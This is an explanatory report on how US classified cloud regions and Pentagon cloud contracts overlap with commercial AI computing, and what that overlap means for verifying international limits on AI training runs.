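# Classified government AI on commercial clouds and frontier-lab models, and what it means for verifying AI agreements

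## What is being separated, and why it matters

Classified government AI is AI that a state runs on computers reserved for classified information. In the United States and several allied countries, some of those computers are in data centres that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle built. These four are hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud computing at the largest scale, and they also own much of the commercial computing used to train and run AI worldwide. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Since 2024 they have also sold those models for classified work, most visibly through the Pentagon's 2026 agreements for its classified networks.

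This overlap matters for any international agreement to limit how AI is developed. Someone would have to check what companies do with their AI chips, and some of those chips will be in rooms that no foreign inspector may enter. Perhaps inspectors could monitor the commercial chips and leave the classified ones alone, but that would work only if they could tell the two apart from outside and nothing important could move from one to the other.

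### Secret computing and where it runs

Governments classify information by the harm its disclosure would do. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 classifies information as secret if its release could cause "serious damage" to national security, and as top secret if the damage could be "exceptionally grave". Governments also use compartments, which restrict a body of information, often about one intelligence source or one weapons programme, to people with a specific need for it. Someone with a top-secret clearance still needs separate admission to each compartment, so a single clearance would not give an inspector access to a whole classified site.

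A computer is classified at the same level as the data it holds. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by Impact Level. IL6 systems hold secret data, and IL7 is a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area that a provider runs as a unit and rents out to customers. In a classified region, the only customers are government bodies and their contractors doing secret or top-secret work. The provider keeps the region separate from its public cloud with an air gap, which means the region has no network connection to the internet. Software, data and AI models get in only when somebody deliberately brings them across. A monitoring scheme that relies on chips sending reports over the internet therefore can't cover these regions.

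This report also distinguishes training a model from running it. In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. Running a model means using the finished weights to answer questions or carry out tasks. An agency that buys a finished model needs only to run it, and most proposals to limit AI target training. But the same chips do both jobs, and the two overlap. An agency may train a finished model further on its own secret documents, usually with far less computing than the original training took. Developers also improve models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding the successes, and much of this kind of training consists of running the model.

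### What inspectors would look for

A verification regime is the set of methods that parties to an agreement use to check whether the others are keeping it. For AI, most designs start from computing, because chips are physical objects that somebody has to buy, house, power and cool. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reduces the task to detecting unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs. An inspector would want to know where the chips are, how many there are, and whether anyone has used them for a training run above an agreed size.

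The usual measure of a training run's size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip is rated at about 10^15 operations a second. If it achieves 40 percent of this in real use, it does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Ten thousand such chips do 4 × 10^18, and they reach 10^25 after 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. A limit in FLOP is therefore also a limit on the number of chips multiplied by the time they run, so an inspector can do much of the checking by counting chips.

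The same paper lists ten methods for doing this counting and sorts them by how much cooperation they need. Satellites can detect the heat of a large data centre, customs records can show where chips went, and a site's electricity use gives a rough estimate of how much computing it does. These methods don't require the suspected state's consent, so in principle they work on classified sites as well as commercial ones. They are also crude, because a state can put a data centre underground or beside a power plant, and energy readings may reveal only large violations. Inspections and interviews with developers need the state's permission, while location tracking and automatic reporting by the chips need rules about hardware. Server racks look the same whatever they are computing, and Wasil and colleagues add that even a visit to a data centre would probably not expose an illicit training run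 unless the chips kept logs of their activity.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two checks. Inspectors would first check that the declared uses of AI chips are what the owner claims. They would then check that there are no undeclared uses, by accounting for everything that known data centres do and making sure that nobody has hidden ones. A classified region that outsiders know about but cannot inspect is a problem of accounting for known data centres.

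For these jobs, the RAND paper proposes six largely independent layers of evidence. One uses security features in the chips, including attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity, software or work that an outsider can check. Two more use separate devices that either tap the traffic between chips or measure physical signals such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. These three could start with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. They expect that the technical layers can probably be circumvented until much more research and building is done. Both papers present designs and neither reports a field trial, so their claim that verification can eventually work is a judgement about engineering that nobody has yet completed.

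The RAND design is meant to check what chips did without exposing models, data or code to theft. This is already difficult when the secrets belong to a company. With a classified cluster, the amount of computing, its timing and its location may also be secret, and an inspector needs those facts first.

### Where the talks between the United States and China stand

No treaty limits the size of training runs or opens data centres to foreign inspectors. So far, the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have only a new dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng set it up and held its first session during trade consultations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The dialogue became official during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington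 that week. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about incidents. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), described the same dialogue and channel but kept the term "artificial intelligence".

Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House did not specify what would count as an incident. She also quoted Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

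Plans for the next session were modest. In a speech on 10 November, carried in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the direct alert channel and an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. A social-media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster cited people involved in the negotiations and named three directions: a shared grading of AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how fast, and a place for AI within the wider relationship. The account argued that two countries that cannot agree on what a major risk is have nothing to coordinate, according to World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*. Neither list includes limits on computing or inspections of data centres.

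Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time military AI came up. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that such systems should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is hard to know how far this agreement can be relied on. No written statement from the talks contains it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes, and Xi's own remarks were more general. He said the two sides should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor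 compliance.

KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that on 20 November Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with Xi. He gave no content, timetable or method. In Shenzhen that same week, he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". By late November the two governments had set the next session of the dialogue for the 27th, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and the two presidents expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

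So a regime that counts chips is hypothetical, and probably not close. But the Shenzhen understanding is a promise about how armed forces use AI, and many of the systems it covers would run on classified networks. If either side wanted to check that the other was keeping the promise, it would face the problem of secret computing, even with no limit on training in force.

Meanwhile, the United States is acting alone to control who gets computing power. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how exported chips are used could one day replace some of the sweeping bans. That possibility gives both governments a commercial reason, as well as a strategic one, to care about verification.

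### One company, two clusters

States that negotiate over AI will almost certainly ask to exclude military and intelligence computing. Some of their reasons are good. A record of when a classified cluster is busy could reveal when an operation is under way, and the cluster's location would help anyone planning to attack it. A monitoring device that a rival helped design could also give that rival's spies access. Much of what such a cluster does, such as translating intercepted messages or planning supply routes, has nothing to do with training a more powerful model, so verifying the agreement doesn't require information about it. A government that doubts its rival's honesty will also want to keep some computing capacity in reserve.

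A hypothetical company owns a commercial cluster of 100,000 AI chips, which an agreement monitors, and a classified cluster of 20,000, which the agreement exempts. Both clusters use the same type of chip from the same factory, and both run the company's best AI model. Some of the engineers hold clearances and work on both clusters. The agreement forbids any training run above 10^26 FLOP without a licence.

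At the rate used earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for each chip, the classified cluster performs 8 × 10^18 operations a second and reaches the limit in about 145 days. The company could therefore break the agreement in secret while the records of its commercial cluster showed no violation. It may not intend to, but a foreign government cannot observe its intentions and has to plan for what the cluster could do.

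If the classified cluster had only 500 chips, the same run would take nearly 16 years, which is too slow to be a concern. Exempting a small cluster therefore weakens an agreement very little, provided that outsiders can tell that the cluster is small.

The number of exempt chips may itself be secret, which would make the commercial chips harder to verify too. Suppose the manufacturer's records show 120,000 chips sold to the company and inspectors find 100,000. If the company has declared 20,000 exempt chips, the declaration accounts for the difference. If the number is secret, the company can attribute any shortfall to classified work. Inspectors could not distinguish a diversion of 20,000 chips to a hidden warehouse from an honest exemption, so even the count of commercial chips, which was supposed to be the easy part, could not rule out diversion.

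This is why an exemption needs a boundary that outsiders can check. Lawmakers tend to define the boundary by purpose. The European Union's AI Act, for example, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This works well enough in domestic law, where a court can demand evidence, but it is almost useless across a border, because an observer can't tell whom a chip serves when identical chips run the same model. Walls, power lines, locations and chip counts are easier to check, though they are harder to interpret under colocation, when military and commercial computing share a site or even a building.

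There are three broad views on how an agreement should treat classified computing. Some people would leave it out altogether, because they think no major military power would sign otherwise. Others would let states keep the contents secret but require them to declare exempt computing and keep it physically apart from commercial computing, so that inspectors could watch the boundary. The most demanding view is that classified computing should be verified too, through technical devices or managed access (inspection rules that let a state hide secrets while still showing that it complies), since any large unchecked cluster could be used for what the agreement forbids.

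## How secret and top-secret cloud regions are built and run

All three views depend on how separate a classified region is from the rest of the company that runs it. The two have a lot in common, largely because the agencies that ordered these regions wanted the same cloud that commercial customers already used.

### From one CIA contract to several providers

In 2013 the CIA signed a $600 million contract, known as C2S, with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Under it, AWS supplied commercial cloud services to all the US intelligence agencies, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026). AWS had opened a government region, GovCloud, in 2011, but it is for unclassified work. Amazon dates its first top-secret region, Top Secret-East, to 2014 and describes it as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited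 for classified work. Its first secret region opened in 2017.

Amazon has since added a second region at each level, starting with Top Secret-West. In June 2025 it announced Secret-West, which it planned to open by the end of the year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (2025). AWS announced the region's launch at its re:Invent conference later that year.

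The government no longer relies on one supplier. C2E, the intelligence agencies' later cloud contract, and JWCC, the Pentagon's shared cloud contract, each cover several companies. Microsoft sells Azure Government Secret and Azure Government Top Secret, and Oracle has air-gapped national security regions. Google offers an air-gapped version of its Distributed Cloud, a package of hardware and software that a customer can install in its own building. An agreement that exempted "classified regions" would have to specify whether the exemption covers a Google system installed in an agency's building.

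### How a secret region works

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, publishes the rules that cloud companies must follow. The 30 January 2025 version, *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), covers everything up to IL6, the secret level. Top-secret systems follow other policies, so the description below is of a secret region. The rules for a top-secret region are presumably at least as strict.

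DISA can't authorise a secret cloud service from a company new to this work until the company has a government contract, because it needs the contract to seek security clearance for its facility. The provider must also give the customer agency a list of every physical location where the data could be stored, and keep the list up to date. The US government therefore already has much of the information it would need to declare these sites under an agreement, but it might not be willing to share that information with a rival.

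The provider then installs servers, storage and network equipment that serve only this region, in a facility approved for secret work. On Pentagon property, this means a secure room approved for "open storage", where secret material doesn't have to be locked in a safe. The equipment has to form a closed environment that includes the systems engineers use to manage it, so an engineer at the company's ordinary control centre can't log in and restart a server.

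Military users connect through SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret network, or over other approved circuits. Outside government property, SIPRNet traffic is encrypted and runs over commercial carriers' lines. DISA also lets officials connect over the internet while travelling, using strong encryption and approved gateways. The air gap is better understood as a strict rule about which networks may exchange data than as complete physical isolation.

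IL6 also has a separate login system. The provider's administrators log in with a physical token tied to the government's certificate system for secret networks, not a company password or badge. They must be US citizens, whereas IL5, the level for the most sensitive unclassified work, also allows other "U.S. persons" such as permanent residents. An IL6 administrator needs at least the background check for a secret clearance, and a more thorough one if the job could affect the whole government. Cleaners need a background check or an escort. The provider must show that its top managers are cleared or can be.

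Getting software into the region is the step that matters most for AI. DISA expects the equipment and software of an IL6 service to be "an exact or close copy" of the provider's commercial offering. But commercial clouds change constantly, so a copy soon falls behind unless somebody keeps bringing in new versions. Operators of air-gapped systems usually do this on physical media or through a guarded one-way link, after a security review. Another company's product that runs on Amazon's cloud needs its own authorisation, although it can rely on the checks Amazon's cloud has already passed. Amazon has extended a partner programme to its Secret and Top Secret clouds to shorten this process for outside software firms.

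Once the region is running, DISA requires regular vulnerability scans and an annual assessment, and it can withdraw an authorisation. The rules also call for the customer to control the encryption keys, which keeps the provider's staff from reading stored data. But unless the contract specifies different terms, the provider owns the logs it needs for billing and planning capacity.

Those logs could help an inspector because billing records show how many machines a customer used and for how long, which is close to what checking a FLOP limit requires. So the provider probably has a usable measure of the computing done in its secret region, even if it knows nothing about the work itself. Much of the evidence needed for verification already exists for ordinary business reasons, but the records are on the classified side, and agencies would want to keep secret when they used the machines.

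Equipment is also harder to move out of a secret region than into it. DISA bars providers on Pentagon sites from reusing storage hardware at a lower classification, and requires them to follow a National Security Agency manual to make the data on discarded devices irretrievable. A company could not simply lend a rack with such storage to its secret customers for a month and then return it to the public cloud.

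### What the two sides still have in common

Classified regions use much of the same technology as the public cloud. The government expansion that Amazon announced in November 2025 uses Nvidia hardware and Amazon's own Trainium chips, both of which Amazon also rents to commercial customers. Agencies also get the same tools, including SageMaker for training and customising models and Bedrock for running them. Most of the engineers who write this software don't need a clearance because they write it for the commercial product, and cleared colleagues install and operate the copy in the classified region.

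Classified and commercial cloud regions share a supply chain until a late stage. AWS's *Integrated homeland defense* describes a single programme of vetted suppliers, custody records and audits for its hardware, and presents it as protection for classified customers too. Because the same company pays for both kinds of region, a chip manufacturer's sales records may not show which kind a chip went to.

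This overlap could help or hinder verification. If manufacturers built a monitoring feature into every chip of a given model, the classified regions would get it too, unless the government ordered a special version. Treaty designers may see an opportunity in this, but security officials seem at least as likely to oppose the feature, even in commercial chips, because any weakness in it would also be present in the secret network. A dispute over classified computing could therefore delay the monitoring of commercial computing.

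### Four degrees of sharing

The claim that military and commercial AI "share infrastructure" can mean four different things. One company may own both. The two may be on the same campus, with a common fence and perhaps a common power supply. They may be in the same building. Or they may run on the same machines, with software keeping the customers separate. Each step makes it harder for an outsider to tell the two apart. Separate campuses have separate electricity supplies, but no outside measurement can distinguish two customers on one server.

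DISA is most concerned about shared machines, and it gives two main reasons. Cloud companies use virtualisation software to divide one physical computer among several customers, and a flaw in that software could let one customer reach another's data. Also, if a court ordered the seizure of a private customer's data, investigators might take Pentagon data stored on the same device.

At IL6 the service must be physically separate from the public and from state and local governments. Federal customers can share machines if software keeps their work separate. The IL5 rule on machines is similar, but the text is not entirely consistent. A general passage accepts logical separation (by software) between IL5 services and other unclassified cloud infrastructure, while the specific IL5 rule requires physical separation from non-federal customers. DISA notes that this part is under review. InfusionPoints'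 *DISA releases Rev 5 Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, a vendor's commentary on the 2024 edition, treats physical separation at IL5 as a firm requirement. It adds that the guide no longer lists it as acceptable for a provider to set aside separate computing and storage for IL5 work inside a service approved only for IL4.

IL5 and IL6 differ most in their requirements for buildings. DISA states that physical space is not a factor in its separation rules "except at Impact Level 6". An IL5 system can therefore be in the same hall as commercial servers, as long as the servers are separate. An IL6 facility must be approved for classified work.

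Even so, the IL6 separation rules don't require a whole building. DISA allows IL6 services to use a category it calls "virtually on-premises", which covers private Pentagon equipment inside a commercial data centre. The equipment must be in its own room or cage, or at least in locked cabinets. Entry requires an electronic token or a biometric check, the space must have cameras and an alarm system, and classified systems may need further protection. Under these rules, a secret system could occupy one secure room in a building full of commercial servers, though that doesn't mean any of the large regions is built this way.

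| Degree of sharing | IL5 (sensitive but unclassified) | IL6 (secret) |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | Allowed | Allowed, under a federal contract |
| Same campus | Allowed; the separation rules set no limit | Allowed, if the facility has approval for secret work |
| Same building | Allowed, if the machines are separate | Allowed in principle, in an approved and protected space |
| Same machines | Only with other federal work | Only with other secret work for the federal government |

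DISA wrote these rules to keep secrets from leaking, not to show a foreign observer where military computing ends. A locked room inside a commercial building is enough to protect the secrets, but a satellite image of the building or its electricity bill wouldn't distinguish the military computing from the commercial computing. An agreement that needed a boundary visible from outside would therefore have to hold the United States to stricter physical separation than the Pentagon requires of its own suppliers.

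### Private firms inside the secret region

Until recently, defence companies generally kept their own classified work on computers at their sites. On 30 June 2026 Amazon offered them an alternative, AWS Secret Cloud for Industry. According to Amazon, the service lets cleared contractors and research institutions run "contractor-owned classified workloads" on AWS at the secret level. A company connects from its existing secure facility over a private line and pays for what it uses. Amazon says it can set up a new classified environment in days, rather than the months a contractor typically needs to buy equipment and prepare a room.

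The service is available in Secret-East and has DISA's provisional authorisation for IL6. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees classified work at private firms, applies the same framework to it as to contractors' own computer rooms. Northrop Grumman was the first contractor to use the service. Amazon is offering up to $20 million in credits to help other contractors move to it.

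Contractors get "their own tenancy" within the region that the Pentagon uses, according to Dave Levy, who runs AWS's public-sector business and is quoted in MeriTalk's *AWS Unveils Classified Cloud for Defense Contractors, New Funding Initiatives*. Infobae's *AWS invertirá USD 1.000 millones para llevar inteligencia artificial a la seguridad* (2026) describes the same infrastructure as the Pentagon's, but in a physically and logically isolated environment. It is unclear whether this means that contractors have separate machines from the Pentagon, or only that the whole region is isolated from the public cloud.

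For an agreement, the more important change is who the customer is. If the text exempted computing "operated for a government", a contractor's own classified project in Secret-East would be a borderline case, because one private firm owns the work and another owns the chips. The published terms cover cleared organisations in the government's industrial security programme, not only companies that make weapons, so an AI developer with the right clearances and a classified project could presumably apply. Levy's pitch, as Infobae quoted it, included training models on sensitive operational data as well as running them.

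Access to the top-secret level is getting easier too. AWS (2025) announced a partnership with Westway Services Group, which provides accredited rooms in Virginia, Missouri and Colorado that are already connected to AWS's top-secret cloud. Getting access normally takes more than three years, but the partners said smaller contractors could now get it in weeks. The partnership offers access to existing computing, and doesn't mean that new AI clusters are being built in those rooms.

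Government agencies are also moving classified work to commercial clouds. Amazon is offering the intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits until October 2030 for work they transfer to its cloud under C2E. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons, opened a cloud with AWS for secret nuclear-weapons data. The agency called it the first cloud environment with enterprise authorisation for such data (NNSA, 2026). It plans to use the cloud for its first work under the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to apply AI to science.

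A contractor's server room with a few hundred AI chips is too small for a training run that would break a limit on large runs, as the 500-chip example showed. If dozens of such rooms close and their work moves to one large cloud region, inspectors have fewer sites to consider, but that region may have enough chips for such a run.

### How large the regions may become

In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for the US government. It plans to begin construction in 2026 and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, but it has not made public how much each region will get. The size of any exemption for classified computing would depend on that split, because GovCloud is unclassified and an agreement might well treat it as ordinary commercial computing.

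As a rough estimate, if each AI chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, the network and the cooling, 1.3 gigawatts could supply about 650,000 chips. The exempt part would be 65,000 chips if a tenth of the capacity were classified, and 585,000 if nine tenths were. Either number is well above the 20,000 chips in the hypothetical company's exempt cluster.

These are plans, and there is little evidence of what Amazon has built so far. In June 2026, Levy still described the 1.3 gigawatts as a goal, according to Washington Technology. The contractor service and the nuclear-weapons cloud opened that month, but neither announcement included the number of chips.

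In August 2026 AWS and Nvidia said they would build "AI factories" for the US government with 100,000 Nvidia chips, as ExecutiveBiz's *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* reported. The project is designed for agencies working at IL6 and above, so most or all of these chips would presumably be used for classified work. It belongs to a wider plan to add 2 million Nvidia chips to Amazon's cloud worldwide in 2027 and 2028. If the 100,000 are included in that total, they make up 5 percent of it. At 2 kilowatts each, they would need 0.2 gigawatts, less than a sixth of the 1.3 gigawatts, although the companies haven't said whether these chips are part of the 1.3-gigawatt plan.

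A five percent exemption could still cover enough chips for a large training run. At the rate used for the hypothetical clusters, 100,000 chips would perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second and reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The newer chips that Amazon plans to install are faster than the H100, on which that rate is based, so they would take less time if all of them worked on one training run. But the government could divide them between secret and top-secret regions, or between the east and west of the country, and an air gap between two regions would stop their chips from training one model together in the usual way. Where the chips are and how they are connected would therefore matter nearly as much as the total number to an outsider judging how much an exemption would weaken an agreement.

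## The Pentagon's shared cloud contract

Amazon hasn't published how its government capacity divides between classified and unclassified work, but records of the Pentagon's cloud purchases are partly public. Much of that buying goes through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), the contract under which military units rent computing from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

### From one supplier to four

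The Pentagon first wanted a single supplier. In 2019 it awarded Microsoft a contract called JEDI, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Amazon challenged the award and questioned whether the first Trump administration had steered it to Microsoft because the president disliked Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive. The Pentagon's inspector general found no evidence of improper influence, but could not determine how far the White House had been involved because the White House restricted access to witnesses. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021, saying that technology had changed during the delays. *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle* (Copp and O'Brien, 2022) reports that the Pentagon awarded the replacement, JWCC, to all four companies in December 2022, with a shared ceiling of $9 billion.

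The ceiling is the most the Pentagon may order, and it may order less. JWCC itself buys very little. It sets the terms for later purchases, which are made through task orders that the four companies can compete for. The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* (2023), which sets out what suppliers must provide, requires services at every classification level, including for field units with poor connections or none. DISA's security rules already call for a close match with commercial equipment and software, and the statement's definition of "commercial parity" adds equivalent prices.

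### One order, from request to payment

A unit that needs computing starts with each company's JWCC catalogue, which only Pentagon users can see. Each catalogue lists every service with its price, security authorisation and the classification level at which the unit may use it. For anything large, the unit describes its needs in writing and a contracting officer invites offers.

The Missile Defense Agency's request, titled "Cloud Environment – Off-Premise Segment 2", appeared on 13 April 2026. The agency wanted computing at IL5, IL6, top secret, and in the compartments above those levels, including storage, databases, AI and machine learning, and cross-domain solutions. Cross-domain solutions are guarded links that pass data between networks of different classification. The work covers research and testing, including the agency's next generation of missile defence.

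Amazon won the order, worth about $397.6 million over two and a half years, as OrangeSlices' *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026) reported in July. It was the only bidder. The public record doesn't show why no other company bid, but switching suppliers is awkward, and the JWCC work statement excludes moving a customer's software and data from one cloud to another.

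After an award, a Pentagon web tool sets up the unit's accounts, and the unit's staff start and stop machines through the supplier's portal. Amazon staff who support the top-secret part of an order need a top-secret clearance and eligibility for intelligence compartments. Orders can be fixed-price, time-and-materials, or a mix of the two. The Pentagon doesn't publish the invoices, but each month the supplier must report the value of every order and the funds spent on it so far.

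In June 2026 the Navy's Neptune Cloud Management Office, which manages cloud services for the Navy and Marine Corps, announced one consolidated task order with each of the four companies. Individual projects now draw on these orders. The Navy expects larger discounts and a clearer view of its spending. Outsiders may find it harder to tell which company supplies a project, because four totals replace the separate orders that would have shown this.

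### Why the totals disagree

Public estimates of JWCC's size range from about $1 billion to more than $7 billion. John Hale of DISA, the agency that runs the contract, cited more than $3 billion in orders awarded in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon officials gearing up for JWCC Next enterprise cloud program solicitation*, published before 2026. In June 2026, DISA's Jeff Marshall cited 205 task orders with a "total lifecycle award" of just over $7.2 billion, according to MeriTalk's *DISA’s Marshall Says Unified Cloud Marketplace Will Expand DOD Cloud Access*. In September, the data firm GovTribe counted about $1 billion in obligations, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract*.

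| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than $3 billion | Before 2026 | Orders awarded, according to Hale |
| Just over $7.2 billion | June 2026 | Lifecycle value of 205 orders, according to Marshall |
| About $1 billion | September 2026 | Money obligated, according to GovTribe |

The awarded value of an order is its total cost if it runs to full term, usually including optional years that the government may never use. An obligation is money the government has legally committed. Agencies often commit funds in instalments as Congress provides them, so obligations trail awards by years. If the Missile Defense Agency committed its $398 million evenly, it would obligate about $159 million a year, and a count of obligations after twelve months would leave out three fifths of the order's value.

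This probably explains most of the gap, especially if many of the 205 orders are recent, but delayed and missing records also widen it. The Pentagon delays the release of award data by up to 90 days for security reasons, and federal rules keep a purchase out of the public database if the required entry would be classified. The $1 billion is therefore best read as a minimum. MeriTalk's *DISA Rebrands JWCC Next as Unified Cloud Marketplace*, also from June 2026, gives a different total for the orders, more than $3.9 billion. That may be an older count, or one that leaves out the optional years.

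GovTribe's data are more useful for comparing the suppliers. Amazon has 55 percent of the obligations, or $564 million, and Microsoft has 28 percent, or $291 million. Google and Oracle share the remaining 17 percent. If classified orders are missing from the data, the true shares could differ at the classification levels that matter most here.

### What contract records reveal about AI computing

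A foreign analyst could learn the buyer, seller, price, duration and classification levels from the Missile Defense Agency's order, but not the number of chips, their location or the work they do. The split of the money between classification levels is also not public. The list of approved locations in the released JWCC work statement is blank, to be filled in after the award.

The price does set a rough upper limit on how much computing the order could buy. If a chip like the H100 rents for $3 an hour, the whole $398 million would buy about 130 million chip-hours, or 6,000 chips running for the full two and a half years. At the rate used earlier, they would do 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, almost twice the limit in the hypothetical agreement. But the order also pays for storage, networks, databases and support. If a tenth of the money went to AI chips, the total would be 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, far below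 the limit. The record is consistent with both cases, so an inspector couldn't use it to determine whether the order buys enough computing to exceed the limit.

Spending is also a poor guide to capacity, because the Pentagon pays for what it uses while Amazon builds data centres with its own money ahead of demand. The $50 billion Amazon plans to invest in government AI and supercomputing is about 90 times its recorded JWCC obligations. Some of that capacity will serve intelligence and civilian agencies that buy under other contracts, but a rival worried about a secret training run would care about the chips that exist, including those nobody has rented yet.

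The Pentagon itself should have much better data. The work statement requires each supplier to report monthly how many physical processor cores are in use on the servers that run JWCC applications, and how many are free for future use. Suppliers must break both figures down by availability zone, a part of a cloud region with its own power and network. They must also report the Pentagon's use as a percentage of their total use and capacity, including commercial customers.

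This is close to the declaration that an agreement with an exemption would need. In the earlier example, inspectors found 100,000 of a company's 120,000 chips and had to take its word about the rest. A report of this kind would let them check the claim about the other 20,000, if they could trust the report. They would first have to convert cores to chips, which is difficult because one AI chip contains thousands of cores and the clause lets suppliers count ordinary processors and AI chips together. The report also covers only JWCC, so it would omit the intelligence agencies' purchases under C2E. A count of busy cores doesn't show whether they were training a model or running one.

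A supplier couldn't give the report to a treaty body on its own initiative. The Department of Defense forbids its suppliers to disclose non-public government information without authorisation, whether or not it is classified, and lists data processing activities as an example of such information. A company that accidentally discloses any must report it within 24 hours. So any declaration of JWCC computing would have to come from the Pentagon or with its permission.

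Another clause requires suppliers to keep control of the hardware and basic software of their JWCC systems, and to be able to change them within eight hours if the government tells them to. A sealed monitoring device that the supplier could not alter or remove might violate this clause unless the Pentagon amended the contract.

### The Cloud One breach

Contract records are also harder to interpret when one military platform uses several suppliers. Cloud One, which the Air Force launched in 2017, runs applications for logistics, personnel, aircraft maintenance and command on the clouds of all four JWCC companies. A fifth company, Leidos, took over management of the platform from SAIC in May 2026 under a $454.9 million contract, according to Minadeo (2026) in *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach*. Someone who looked up the Leidos contract would learn who manages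 the platform, but little about how much computing each of the four cloud companies supplied.

Reuters reported on 27 November that intruders had got into Cloud One (Stone and Satter, 2026, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*). The Air Force had discovered the breach in October while preparing an upgrade, according to TechRadar's *US Air Force cloud computing platform reportedly hacked in worrying cyberattack*. The hackers had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the layer from which administrators manage the whole platform. One of Reuters' sources compared it to "a universal remote" that might let someone check the status of military aircraft or follow shipments of spare parts. The Air Force stopped moving new applications to Cloud One and barred updates to those already there, and some users lost their administrator rights, according to Engadget's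 *Hackers reportedly infiltrated the Air Force's cloud systems*.

A day later, an anonymous person familiar with the incident gave a much milder account, calling it a minor nuisance that had affected no mission-critical or classified systems, according to the Associated Press' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system but critical parts not impacted* (2026). This person dated the intrusion to early 2026, which would mean it went unnoticed for months, and said the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command had since dealt with the threat.

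The two accounts are partly compatible, because Reuters' sources described what the hackers could have reached and the Associated Press' source described what they harmed. But a breach that was only a nuisance wouldn't usually lead to a freeze on updates and an inquiry by two White House councils. Taylar Rajic of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Minadeo that she didn't accept the reassurance, since personnel and logistics data are also valuable to an adversary. Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's former chief software officer, was harsher about the slow detection, though he resigned in 2021 and has since criticised the service's handling of Cloud One. The Air Force has declined to discuss the details, and nobody has publicly identified the hackers or what they took.

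The control plane is the part most relevant to verification, because software that manages machines across four clouds presumably holds a current list of them. That list would be far more useful to an inspector than four sets of contract records, but it would be just as useful to a spy. After this breach, the Air Force will probably be even less willing to connect anything built for outsiders to the control plane.

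### The successor contract and a new study

DISA is already replacing JWCC. On 8 September 2026 it invited bids for JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace Core, with a ceiling of $21.6 billion over five years and an option for five more. Bids were due on 6 October. The competition is open to US-based hyperscale cloud companies, and customers across the federal government will be able to buy through the contract, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Opens Bidding on $21.6B UCM Core Cloud Contract*. Marshall expects the award between July and September 2027, later than the early-2027 date Hale gave.

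The new ceiling is 2.4 times the old one, but the Pentagon has obligated so little of the old one that the increase is weak evidence of future spending. The planned services are better evidence of where the contract is heading. Draft documents from May call for AI at every classification level, with tools for labelling data and training models, and for portable data centres that keep working when their connection fails. If these plans hold, agencies will be able to use a standard contract to order both model training and finished models on secret and top-secret systems.

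A companion contract, Premier, will admit smaller cloud companies and software firms. Washington Technology reports that the final solicitation is expected in early 2027 and the awards in the third quarter. If an agreement exempted classified computing, more companies might then hold exempt chips, and the four hyperscalers' records would cover a smaller share of the total.

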